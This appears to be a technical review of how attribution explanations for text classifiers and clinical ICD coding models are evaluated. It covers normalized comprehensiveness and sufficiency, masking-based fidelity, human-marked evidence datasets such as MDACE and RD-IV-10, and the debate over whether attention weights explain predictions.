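| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
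| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Rankings of models changed more than rankings of attribution methods in every case except sufficiency on SNLI. The SNLI and AG-News figures are rough because only three models were trained on each of these datasets.

The method rankings are stable mostly because of the normalization formula. On a single text, all attribution methods for one model share the same limits, so normalization can't change their order. The order can change only in the average over many texts, because normalization gives more weight to texts whose limits are close together. Comparisons within one model therefore hardly need the correction.

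Normalization mattered more on short texts. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues think this is because a model uses only a few words of a long text. Most individual removals then have no effect, which pushes comprehensiveness towards one and sufficiency towards zero for every model. The medical coding evaluation uses long texts but stops after 100 tokens to avoid this, so its limits probably can't be assumed to converge across models.

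They also recommend normalizing when two models differ only in their random seed, because small differences in the parameters can change the limits. The argument is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. No two of the twelve models differ only in seed or only in training objective. It is still unknown how far the limits move when the same architecture is trained on the same records with a different loss.

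### What normalized scores still can't settle

Some differences between models remained after normalization. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a comprehensiveness of 0.63 for the BERT model and 0.29 for the RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. The normalized scores were 0.75 and 0.44. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues suspect that attribution methods rely on simplifying assumptions, such as words acting independently, that fit the RoBERTa model less well.

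A gap that remains after normalization is better evidence of a difference in faithfulness than a gap in the raw scores, but the comparison still has two problems, both visible in the toy models. Random rankings have a normalized score of 0.50 for Models A and B, 0.33 for the OR model and 0.67 for the AND model, so a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.6 is well above chance for the OR model and below chance for the AND model.

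A single ranking may also be unable to reach both limits. Every ranking with perfect comprehensiveness for the AND model starts with one input from each pair. The lowest-ranked inputs then also include one from each pair, so the output quickly falls to zero when they are removed. The normalized sufficiency of such a ranking is at least 0.64, where 0 would be perfect. No attribution method could do better without giving up some comprehensiveness, so the poor score comes from the model.

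### When masking never changes the answer

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) show in *Robust Infidelity* that counting how many words must be masked before the prediction changes does not avoid the problem of limits. They used Integrated Gradients to rank the tokens of about 200 texts per model and dataset, for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on the same four datasets. They then replaced the tokens with a placeholder for unknown words, starting with the highest-ranked, until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of tokens replaced, so a high score means that few replacements were needed.

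| Dataset | Macro F1, BERT | Macro F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Prediction never changed, BERT | Prediction never changed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35% | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia toxic comments | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9% | 86% |
| Civil Comments | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88% | 94% |
| Climate tweets | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5% | 14% |

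BERT and RoBERTa are equally accurate on the Wikipedia comments, but BERT's fidelity score is more than twice as high. This is because RoBERTa's answer never changed on 86% of the comments, however many words were missing. These comments count as fully masked and add nothing to the score.

RoBERTa's fidelity of 11.8 must therefore come entirely from the other 14% of comments, which gives them an average of 11.8 / 0.14, or about 84. On these comments, the answer changed after about 16% of the tokens were replaced. The same calculation for BERT gives an average of about 33, so its answer changed only after about two-thirds of the tokens were replaced. RoBERTa had the lower fidelity score, but its answer changed sooner than BERT's when it changed at all.

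RoBERTa probably classifies heavily masked comments as harmless, while BERT probably classifies them as toxic. RoBERTa would then keep its prediction on nearly all of the harmless comments, which make up about 91% of the total, and change it quickly on the toxic ones. BERT would change its prediction on harmless comments once little text was left. The shares of comments on which the prediction never changed, 86% for RoBERTa and 9% for BERT, fit this explanation well. If it is right, the gap in fidelity mostly reflects how the two models classify text with almost no words.

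Crothers and colleagues point out that RoBERTa's behavior may even be preferable. Removing words from an inoffensive comment is very unlikely to make it toxic, so a good classifier should still classify it as non-toxic. They suggest calling the score "sensitivity to iterative masking" and advise against using it to compare the interpretability of different models. They also found that adversarial training had no consistent effect on the score.

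Scores based on probabilities are similarly unreliable for heavily masked text. In one of their examples, a movie review contains the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words". Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of a positive review from 99.1% to 71.7%. Replacing more words raised the probability again, and it reached 94.8% when only "words" was left. The attribution method had found the important words, but its score would be low if averaged over all the steps.

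Normalizing by the limits doesn't remove this kind of oddity, because the limits also come from masked texts. The search for the upper limit looks for the masks that lower the output most, much as an adversarial attack would. If an unusual combination of masks sharply lowers a model's output, its upper limit rises and its normalized comprehensiveness falls, even if the explanation is no worse. This could affect comparisons between the standard model and models trained to resist attacks or handle masks, because their outputs may drop less sharply.

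### A cheaper correction

A simpler correction takes only one extra run of the model per text. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested evidence marked by people on six datasets with several types of model. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but on five of the datasets the marked evidence was less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. They concluded that the scores depend heavily on the model, and proposed dividing each drop by what they call the null difference:

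null difference = output for the full text − output for an empty text

This normalization corrects for a model's default answer. In a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia, a RoBERTa model predicted "no attack" for an empty comment, so an explanation with no words looked perfectly sufficient for that class. After the correction, the marked evidence for "no attack" was barely more informative than an empty text. On FEVER, the correction evened out a difference in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) adopts the normalization as a fairer basis for comparing models and tasks.

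The null difference does not correct for how many words a model uses or how it combines them. All four toy models output 1 with every input present and 0 with none, so their null difference is 1 and the correction changes none of their scores. Model B still scores 0.90 and Model A 0.75.

### The medical coding scores

The medical coding study divides each drop by the original output. This is the same as dividing by the null difference if the output for an empty record is zero. That is probably nearly true for most codes, since keeping up to 100 random tokens already lowers the output by more than 90% on average. So this division also leaves the limits as different as before.

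Edin and colleagues write that AOPC is unsuitable for comparisons across models, and they question two earlier studies of robust text classifiers for using it that way. But they also show unnormalized comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores for their five training methods side by side, and they conclude from these that sufficiency was about twice as high (worse) for attention in the attention-supervised model as for AttInGrad in the model trained with token masking. Since both the model and the attribution method differ, the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to better explanations.

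They report a random ranking for every training method. Its comprehensiveness was between 0.02 and 0.04 and its sufficiency between 0.92 and 0.95, so the five kinds of model react about equally to losing arbitrary words. This makes it less likely that one of them is more sensitive to mask tokens, but it doesn't show that their limits are equal. Models A and B both have a random score of 0.625, yet their upper limits are 0.75 and 0.90.

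Researchers often compare faithfulness scores across models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC scores this way. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study how removing attention layers from language models affects the faithfulness of explanations. Removing these layers may well change the limits on the scores a model can get.

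Full normalization takes too much computation for medical coding. At each step, a beam search of width 5 tries adding each remaining token to each of five orders. For a record of 2,000 tokens, this takes 5 × (2,000 + 1,999 + … + 1), or about ten million, masked inputs per limit. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues needed about ten minutes on an A100 GPU for a text of 512 tokens. Scaling this up suggests around ten hours for one code in one record. Every code needs its own search, and the 61 test summaries have about 14 codes each. Doing this for all fifty models would take over 400,000 hours, compared with about 900 hours to train them. The total could be even higher, since the AG-News models needed a beam of 1,000 before their limits stopped changing.

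Masking passages instead of single tokens would make normalization feasible. If one divides the record into 100 passages of 20 tokens and sums the attribution scores within each, a beam search of width 5 needs about 50,000 masked inputs to find both limits. By the same rough scaling, all fifty models would take about 1,100 hours. The result would show whether an explanation finds the right passages rather than the right words, but a coder checking a suggestion mainly needs the passage.

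### A procedure for comparing training methods

Given these problems, a comparison of attention-based and gradient-based explanations across training methods could proceed as follows:

1. Rank the attribution methods within each trained model, separately for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The methods share the model's limits, so their order means something even without normalization.

2. Compare these rankings between training methods. If gradients beat attention under standard training and attention beats gradients under attention-supervised training, the training has changed which explanation one should prefer. The rankings cannot show whether attention improved or gradients got worse, and they would miss an improvement shared by all methods. The size of the lead is not comparable either, since Model A has only 0.25 between its limits and Model B has 0.55.

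3. Report a random ranking for every model, masking as many tokens as for the real explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) matches the average number of tokens in this way. A difference between the random scores of two models is a warning that they react differently to masking itself.

4. Normalize wherever the claim is that one model's explanations are more faithful than another's. If normalizing everything costs too much, use a random sample of records and codes, or mask passages. Normalize the random ranking as well, because chance performance can differ between models even on the normalized scale.

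5. Train each kind of model with several seeds and compare the attribution methods within each run. Attention and gradients explain the same trained model in each run, so the number of runs in which attention scores higher is more informative than two separate averages. If the normalized scores of ten standard models vary as much among themselves as they differ from those of the robust models, the difference between training methods may be due to chance.

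## Checking explanations against evidence marked by people

Faithfulness scores are hard to compare between models because the best possible score differs from model to model, but evidence spans give every model the same target. If professional coders marked "HTN" as the evidence for I10, then "HTN" is the target for all fifty models that Edin and colleagues trained, and checking an explanation against it doesn't require masking any text.

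Overlap with marked evidence measures plausibility, so it can improve even when faithfulness declines. If the explanation highlights "lisinopril" under standard training and "HTN" after different training, the model may have learned to use "HTN", or it may still use the drug while its explanation has become less faithful. Masking "HTN" can distinguish these cases, because the output should barely drop if the model still relies on the drug.

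### MDACE

Most tests of this kind in medical coding use MDACE, which *Code Like Humans* (2025) still counts among the very few public datasets that link codes to evidence in long clinical notes. To create it, Cheng and colleagues hired two teams of two professional coders. One team coded 302 admissions as inpatient stays, and the other coded 52 of the same admissions for professional-fee ("Profee") billing.

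Coders normally stop looking once they have enough evidence for a code. The inpatient team did this, while the Profee team had instructions to mark all the evidence. The inpatient team marked about 13 spans for 11 codes per admission, just over one per code. The Profee team marked about 107 spans for 31 codes, more than three per code. The 61 test summaries in Edin and colleagues' comparison use the inpatient team's sparser marking.

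The coders first marked three trial admissions independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.53 for the inpatient team and 0.24 for the Profee team. After they reviewed each other's work and a supervisor settled the remaining disputes, it rose to 0.97 and 0.96. Because the higher figures were reached after discussion, they don't show that two coders working alone would mark the same text. A common and harmless cause of the early disagreements was that the coders had marked the same or similar evidence in different places.

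Even the Profee team probably missed some evidence. Beckh and colleagues found 331 codes in common across 118 notes that both teams had worked on. The inpatient team's evidence was a strict subset of the Profee team's for only 55 of these codes. If "strict" has its mathematical meaning, the 55 excludes codes for which both teams marked identical evidence, so it may understate how well the teams agreed.

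### Missing spans and different codes

Good explanations score poorly when coders mark only some of the relevant evidence. Suppose a record mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked one mention. An explanation that highlights all four has a precision of 25%, and one that highlights a single unmarked mention has a precision of zero.

Cheng and colleagues therefore also used position-independent matching, which accepts "hypertension" wherever it appears in the record. For attention-supervised models, this raised token precision from 37% to 69% on the inpatient team's notes, but only from 33% to 41% on the Profee team's. This means many of the apparent errors on the inpatient notes were the right words in an unmarked place. However, position-independent matching can also accept false matches, such as counting "hr" as "heart rate" where it means "hour".

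Beckh and colleagues found that the inpatient team marked evidence mostly at the beginning and end of documents, and on average no earlier than the Profee team. This does not fit Edin and colleagues' suggestion that coders might always mark the first mention, which would make sparse marking easy to correct for.

Another weakness of MDACE is that its codes differ from the ones the models were trained on. The coders coded each admission from scratch in ICD-10, and their codes were then converted to ICD-9 using a table. The inpatient team confirmed only 45% of the hospital's original codes. More than 37% of the admissions had no operative notes, so the coders could not assign the procedure codes that make up a third of the missing codes. Cheng and colleagues suspect that changes in coding guidelines also contributed to the differences.

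Li and colleagues calculated that the hospital's codes and MDACE's overlap by an average of 37% per record for all codes, and by only 15% for the 50 most common ones. Of the 1,281 codes the hospital used for these admissions, 725 never appear in MDACE. When they ran PLM-ICD on these records, 78% of its eight most probable codes matched the hospital's, but only 55% matched MDACE's. The drop is partly because MDACE has fewer codes per record (11.6 against 17.5), which leaves fewer for the model to match. Still, a test on MDACE provides little evidence about the explanations for codes that its coders left out, including many procedures.

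Some of the marked spans don't justify their code on their own. Beckh and colleagues found that one span marked for a personal history of nicotine dependence consisted of "in the distant past", taken from a sentence about smoking. They suspect a missing link to another span or an oversight. The annotation tool could not join separate pieces of text into one span, and Cheng and colleagues noticed that coders sometimes left out words, marking "effusions" instead of "bilateral pleural effusions". An explanation that highlights the whole phrase then loses precision because it includes the words the coder left out.

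### RD-IV-10

Li and colleagues created RD-IV-10 (2026) to avoid these problems. They gave annotators discharge summaries from the newer MIMIC-IV database, along with the hospital's ICD-10 codes, and asked them to highlight all the text that supported each code.

| | MDACE | RD-IV-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 354 | 150 |
| Codes per document | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| Spans per document | 14.1 | 35.9 |
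| Tokens per span | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Overlap with the hospital's codes | 37.0% | 93.2% |
| The same for the 50 most common codes | 14.6% | 83.9% |

The total of 354 documents in MDACE counts the 52 Profee admissions twice. The overlap for RD-IV-10 is below 100% because the annotators found no support in the text for some of the hospital's codes.

RD-IV-10 has more evidence for each code than MDACE, but it isn't clearly more reliable. Its main annotator had a bachelor's degree in medicine, whereas professional coders marked MDACE. A second annotator, with a master's degree in medicine, independently marked some of the codes in 13 documents. The second annotator marked 80% of the tokens the first had marked, but the first had marked only 44% of the second's. Even with 35.9 spans per document, RD-IV-10 may therefore leave out a lot of supporting text. The average token F1 between the two annotators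 was 53%, so a model can't reasonably be expected to score anywhere near 100%.

The annotators also interpreted evidence broadly and included medications. They marked "aspirin" and "Plavix" as support for the long-term use of anticoagulants. Professional coders would probably have objected, because both are antiplatelet drugs and antiplatelet use has its own code.

RD-IV-10 can't directly replace MDACE in the comparison of training methods, because Edin and colleagues' models predict ICD-9 codes. One would first have to train new models on MIMIC-IV.

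### Measures of overlap

Suppose coders marked two spans in a record, "essential hypertension" and "HTN", as evidence for I10. An explanation gives "hypertension" a score of 0.40, "lisinopril" 0.20, a full stop 0.15, "HTN" 0.10 and "essential" 0.05, with lower scores for everything else. With a threshold of 0.12, the explanation highlights "hypertension", "lisinopril" and the full stop.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
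|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of highlighted tokens that coders marked | 1 of 3 |
| Recall | Share of marked tokens that the explanation highlights | 1 of 3 |
| Token F1 | 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) | 0.33 |
| Span recall | Share of marked spans with at least one highlighted token | 1 of 2 |
| Empty explanations | Share of explanations with no token above the threshold | This one is not empty |
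| Recall at 5 | Share of marked tokens among the five with the highest scores | 3 of 3 |

This explanation looks poor by token F1 and perfect by recall at 5, although both are computed from the same scores. For a coder who needs to find the right passage, span recall may be the most relevant measure, because one highlighted word is usually enough to locate it. F1 is stricter about multi-word evidence. In a sample of 50 outputs from an attention-supervised model, Cheng and colleagues found that the model exactly matched 30 of 33 one-word spans but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For example, it would highlight "peptic" instead of "peptic ulcer disease".

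The rate of empty explanations is of little use by itself. In Edin and colleagues' tests, attention rollout produced no empty explanations, but its F1 was only about 3% even for correctly predicted codes.

### The threshold needs marked evidence

Edin and colleagues set each explanation method's threshold to maximize F1 on the 60 validation summaries with marked evidence. Token F1, span recall and the rate of empty explanations therefore depend on human annotation even when the model was trained without it. Recall at 5 uses no threshold, so a hospital without marked evidence could highlight the five highest-scored tokens for each code, though at least four of those highlights would be superfluous wherever the evidence is a single token.

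Highlighting a fixed number of tokens can also distort a comparison with human evidence. Li and colleagues highlighted the 200 most-attended tokens for each code, and PLM-ICD's token F1 on part of RD-IV-10 was 4.3%. They concluded that attention explanations do not align with human ones. But the highlights covered 173,633 tokens in total, while people had marked 12,517, so F1 could not have exceeded 13.4% even if the highlights had included every marked token. In a separate test on the 50 most common codes, highlighting 50 tokens instead of 200 raised PLM-ICD's F1 from 2.8% to 9.5%. These scores mostly reflect how much text was highlighted, though attention may well be a poor match for human evidence.

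### Two models on 586 cases

Beckh and colleagues examined two of Edin and colleagues' models in more detail, one trained with attention supervision and one with input gradient regularization. They chose these models for their good explanation scores, so an average training run would probably score worse. They used AttInGrad to explain both models' predictions.

The test set has 586 cases, which Beckh and colleagues call evidence spans. However, each case seems to be one code in one record, because the match types compare all the highlights for a code with all of its marked spans.

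| Match type | Meaning | Attention-supervised | Gradient-regularized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The highlighted and marked tokens are the same | 89 | 65 |
| Proximate | Every marked span has a highlighted token, and any other highlights are within ten tokens | 101 | 124 |
| Partial | There is some overlap, but the explanation misses a marked span or has a highlight further away | 283 | 266 |
| No match | The highlighted and marked tokens do not overlap | 104 | 116 |
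| Empty | No token is above the threshold | 9 | 15 |

The attention-supervised model found at least one correct token in 81% of cases and the gradient-regularized model in 78%. Partial matches are by far the most common type, but some of them are very good explanations. The models often highlighted repeated mentions of a term, such as "hypertension" in four places. If the coder marked only one of those mentions, the explanation counts as a partial match instead of an exact one.

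The two models had the same match type in 74% of cases, compared with about 31% expected if their match types were unrelated. They may still have highlighted different words in those cases, since two partial matches can overlap with different parts of the marked evidence. In 38 of the 40 cases where the attention-supervised model had an exact match and the other model didn't, the other model had a proximate or partial match.

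Two of the paper's authors, who had basic medical knowledge, then read the cases with no match. They judged that the highlighted words had the right meaning in 46% of these cases for the attention-supervised model and 53% for the gradient-regularized one. A case counted only if every marked token had an equivalent, such as "obese" for "obesity". They did not consider context, so "hypertension" would have passed even if it came from a relative's medical history.

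Counting these cases as correct raises the totals to about 89% and 88%, which shrinks the attention-supervised model's lead from three percentage points to less than one. The model may owe part of its lead to having learned which mention coders tend to mark. This would help on MDACE but would be of little use to a coder who only needs to see one good mention.

It is not always clear whether a highlighted word should count as evidence. The models highlighted "ACE" for hypertension, "acyclovir" (an antiviral drug) alongside "shingles", and "anxiety" alongside "depression" for a depressive disorder. Beckh and colleagues accept that a drug taken before the hospital stay can indicate a disease, but think it should not be the main explanation and that a drug given after the diagnosis explains nothing. RD-IV-10's annotators marked drugs as evidence, so a highlighted drug could count as correct there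 but as an error on the other dataset.

In another failure, the tokenizer split "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", written in capitals, into nine pieces, and neither model highlighted the relevant ones. Beckh and colleagues suggest highlighting whole words, because a fragment such as "pirin" from "aspirin" is hard to understand.

### Correct predictions and missed codes

The 586 cases include codes that the models failed to predict. The attention-supervised model predicted 374 of them and the gradient-regularized model 379, so more than a third of the explanations are for codes that the software would not have suggested. Edin and colleagues report separate scores for correct and missed codes. For the models with standard training, the averages in percent are:

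| Measure | Attention, correct | Attention, missed | Input times gradient, correct | Input times gradient, missed | AttInGrad, correct | AttInGrad, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 39.6 | 27.7 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 43.9 | 35.7 |
| Span recall | 62.7 | 32.5 | 51.9 | 34.4 | 65.3 | 46.3 |
| Recall at 5 | 44.5 | 31.9 | 40.3 | 30.0 | 48.4 | 37.9 |
| Empty explanations | 9.1 | 47.2 | 4.6 | 20.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |

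Combining correct and missed codes hides a difference between attention and input times gradient. Attention clearly outperforms input times gradient on correct codes, with a span recall of 62.7% against 51.9%. On missed codes, attention's span recall is slightly lower than that of input times gradient, and nearly half of its explanations are empty.

The combined score also depends on the model's accuracy. At the span recall the table gives for attention, a model that predicts 80% of the codes would score about 57% overall, and one that predicts 60% would score about 51%, even if their explanations were equally good within each group.

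Low overlap for a missed code may even be a sign of faithfulness. If a model gives I10 a probability of 0.05 because it doesn't recognize "HTN", a faithful explanation of that output should not highlight "HTN". The marked evidence shows what the model should have used, and the model may have missed the code because it didn't use that evidence. Correct predictions are a better test because the model had to find some support for the code, although it could still have relied on the wrong words.

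Coders using the software would see explanations for correct and wrong suggestions, but not for missed codes. Beckh and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers at least report how many wrong suggestions they left out of the plausibility scores. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need no marked evidence, so researchers can still use them to test the explanations for those suggestions.

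## Results under standard training

Under standard training, the loss depends only on the predicted codes, so the model can attend to any words that help it predict them. In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They mostly studied recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, but their arguments also apply to newer medical coding models.

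### The case against attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights can be a faithful explanation only if they are consistent with other measures of importance and if very different weights would not lead to the same prediction. They tested both conditions on eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention is consistent with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when one word is removed. Attention correlated only weakly with either, while gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated well with each other. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reject much of the paper but find this part convincing.

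A weak correlation between two measures shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. *Order in the Court* (2021) says that explanation methods generally tend to disagree. The agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both can fail in the same way. For example, when a record repeats a diagnosis, both can score every mention low, while attention can weight them all highly.

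To test exclusivity, Jain and Wallace first shuffled the trained weights among the words of each test document. Then, for each document, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction almost the same. Such weights were easy to find. For example, if three positions have values of 3, 3 and 0, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give the same output, 2.4, as weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

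This shows that a position can receive high attention without being necessary for the prediction. The original weights may still accurately describe the original calculation, in which 1.8 of the 2.4 came from the first position.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention weights cannot vary this freely, because the attention layer computes them from the encoded text using parameters trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each document, so they did not show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Finding these alternatives was also easy, because a binary classifier reduces a document to one number and an average movie review in their data has 179 weights to adjust.

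### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using recurrent classifiers and six of the same datasets. Two of the datasets consist of MIMIC-III records, one for predicting whether a patient has diabetes and the other for telling chronic from acute anemia.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether attention improves performance by fixing all attention weights to the same value. This lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on two news datasets, which the paper then excluded because attention can't explain a model's predictions if the model performs about as well without it. The largest drop was on the Diabetes dataset, from 0.775 to 0.706. The test can rule out a dataset, but it can't show that attention weights explain predictions faithfully where attention does help.

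Next, they trained the same model with eight seeds to see how much attention varies by chance. Attention was stable on short movie-review sentences but varied considerably for patients without diabetes, perhaps because few words in a record show that a disease is absent. Finding very different weights for such a patient is therefore weak evidence against attention as an explanation, since another seed might have produced them.

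The third test uses the recurrent model's attention weights in a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word without context and averages the words using weights fixed in advance. If the recurrent model's attention falls on informative words, its weights should help the simple network.

For the last test, they trained a complete "adversary" model to match the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible:

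Loss = difference in predictions − λ · KL(adversary's attention ‖ original attention)

Requiring one set of parameters to produce the alternative weights for every document fixes the main flaw in the earlier search. The table gives the F1 scores of the recurrent model and of the simple network with each of four sets of weights.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Movie reviews | Short review sentences |
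|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Simple, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

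On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the recurrent model's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. So the recurrent model's attention tended to fall on informative words.

Whole models can also make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention. On diabetes, one adversary had the same F1 score as the original model (0.775), although their attention differed by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.409, on a scale from 0 to 0.693. The differences were smaller than those from Jain and Wallace's search, which Wiegreffe and Pinter say exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate.

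They also stress that the adversary's weights were poor guides for the simple network on three of the four datasets, and conclude that the original attention had learned something meaningful. That conclusion seems right, but the result isn't evidence about faithfulness. An adversary's encoder might move the information about diabetes to the position of a comma, which its last layer then attends to. The comma would be useless to a network that sees words without context, but the weights would correctly show which position the adversary's last layer used.

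The adversary's attention doesn't prove the original attention wrong, because the adversary is a different model, and two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. It does show that the task doesn't force a model to attend to the informative words. Ordinary training often produces a model that does, but it may not with a different random seed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that adversarial attention distributions should worry anyone who wants a faithful one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the debate relied mainly on experiments, which makes it risky to apply either conclusion to a new architecture.

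### How much the encoder matters

In the same year, Serrano and Smith asked the narrower question of whether attention correctly ranks the encoded positions, regardless of which words the information came from. They tested this minimal requirement by making their removals after the encoder.

Attention weights carried some information about which sentences affected the prediction. In roughly 8% to 12% of documents, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the class predicted by the hierarchical models but removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in 1% to 3%. But gradients ranked the positions better. In every model with an encoder, removing positions in gradient order changed the class sooner than removing them in attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse.

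The most relevant result for medical coding is Serrano and Smith's comparison of three types of model: those with recurrent encoders, which mix information across the whole text, those with convolutional encoders, which reach only two words to either side, and those with no encoder. With attention over single words, models with no encoder needed the fewest removals to change the predicted class, and recurrent models needed the most. In models with no encoder, attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better.

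They infer that a recurrent encoder spreads the signal from a few words over many positions. If so, much of the trouble with attention would come from the encoder rather than the attention layer. PLM-CA, the medical coding model, falls between the convolutional and recurrent models in this respect, because its encoder mixes information within segments of 128 tokens.

Their test counts only changes in the predicted class, so it misses a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.60. It also leaves out documents whose class never changed, even after every position was removed.

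### Scores of the standard medical coding model

Edin and colleagues masked words instead of encoded positions, so their scores reflect the encoder as well as the attention layer. The table gives the averages and standard deviations over ten seeds for the model with standard training. Token F1 measures overlap with the evidence that coders marked, for correct and missed codes together.

| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Token F1, % |
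|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.08 | 0.4 ± 0.1 |
| Attention | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 36.6 ± 5.3 |
| Attention rollout | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 3.1 ± 0.2 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 34.8 ± 5.0 |
| Input times gradient | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 31.6 ± 1.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 31.9 ± 3.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 31.2 ± 1.5 |
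| AttInGrad | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 41.5 ± 3.2 |

Every method is far better than chance, so the strongest reading of "attention is not explanation" is false for this model. Attention has better comprehensiveness than input times gradient (0.82 against 0.75) but worse sufficiency (0.29 against 0.17). AttInGrad, the product of the two, has the best comprehensiveness, and its sufficiency lies between theirs.

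Gradients' lead on sufficiency is more secure than attention's lead on comprehensiveness, which is 0.07. Attention's comprehensiveness scores have a standard deviation of 0.08 across seeds, so attention probably did worse than gradients in some runs. AttInGrad's lead over attention is only 0.04. The three gradient-based methods differ by at most 0.02 on either measure, so the many extra gradient calculations in Integrated Gradients did not improve its results.

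For one of the ten models, Edin and colleagues also tried LIME and KernelSHAP, which are slow methods that repeatedly hide words. LIME's token F1 was 36.1%, compared with 38.3% for attention and 39.9% for AttInGrad on the same model, although LIME found slightly more of the marked spans than AttInGrad (58.4% against 55.3%). KernelSHAP's token F1 was 21.5%, perhaps because it needs more samples than was practical for such long records. There are no faithfulness scores for these methods.

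Rollout's scores look contradictory. Its overlap with marked evidence is close to nothing, but its comprehensiveness is thirteen times that of a random ranking. Both would make sense if rollout usually identified the right 128-token segment and then ordered the words within it more or less at random. Suppose the model needs exactly one word, and that word is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 128. The expected comprehensiveness over the first 100 masked tokens is then:

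(100 + 99 + … + 1) / (100 × 128) = 0.39

This is exactly the measured value. The same assumptions predict a sufficiency of 0.61. The measured sufficiency is better, at 0.47, possibly because other words in the segment can partly replace the important one. The exact match on comprehensiveness may be luck, since real predictions seldom depend on one word. Still, the calculation supports the suspicion that rollout loses the order of words within a segment.

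### Why neither family wins on both measures

If each word contributed separately to the output, a method that did better on comprehensiveness would also do better on sufficiency. For example, a word with rank 20 is missing from steps 20 to 100 of the comprehensiveness test (81 steps) and from steps 1 to 19 of the sufficiency test (19 steps). These counts add up to 100 for every word, so the two scores would always add up to 1, and any ranking that raised comprehensiveness would lower, and so improve, sufficiency by the same amount.

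The measured scores sum to more than 1 for attention (1.11), attention times its gradient (1.05) and AttInGrad (1.08), and to less than 1 for input times gradient (0.92), Integrated Gradients (0.93) and DeepLIFT (0.94). The split between the families must therefore come largely from words that interact, and two kinds of interaction would produce it.

Repeated evidence is one reason gradients can score lower than attention on comprehensiveness. If a record mentions hypertension five times, each mention can get a similar attention weight, so all five rank near the top. Masking the top-ranked words then removes the evidence quickly, which gives high comprehensiveness. Gradients tend to underrate repeated evidence, so some mentions can rank much lower. The output stays high until those are masked too, which lowers comprehensiveness. Sufficiency isn't affected, because one highly ranked mention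 is enough.

Attention may also miss a word because the encoder combines information from several words. Suppose the model needs both "history" and "smoking" to predict a code. The gradient is large for both, since changing either changes the output. But the encoder may copy the information from "history" to the position of "smoking", and the code's attention then falls only on that position. "History" gets almost no weight and drops out of the top 100 words. The sufficiency test keeps only the top-ranked words, so it removes "history" and the model's output drops sharply.

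This account is consistent with how concentrated the scores are. Edin and colleagues report an entropy of 0.74 for input times gradient, 0.50 for attention and 0.28 for AttInGrad, where lower entropy means more concentrated scores. When a few positions take most of the weight, the order of the remaining words depends on tiny differences. AttInGrad has the same problem because it multiplies the input times gradient score by the attention weight.

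Nobody has tested this explanation directly. One could do so by checking whether attention's lead on comprehensiveness is larger, as the explanation predicts, for codes whose evidence recurs than for codes whose evidence appears once. Mask tokens may also affect the sums, especially in the sufficiency test, where about 95% of the record is masked.

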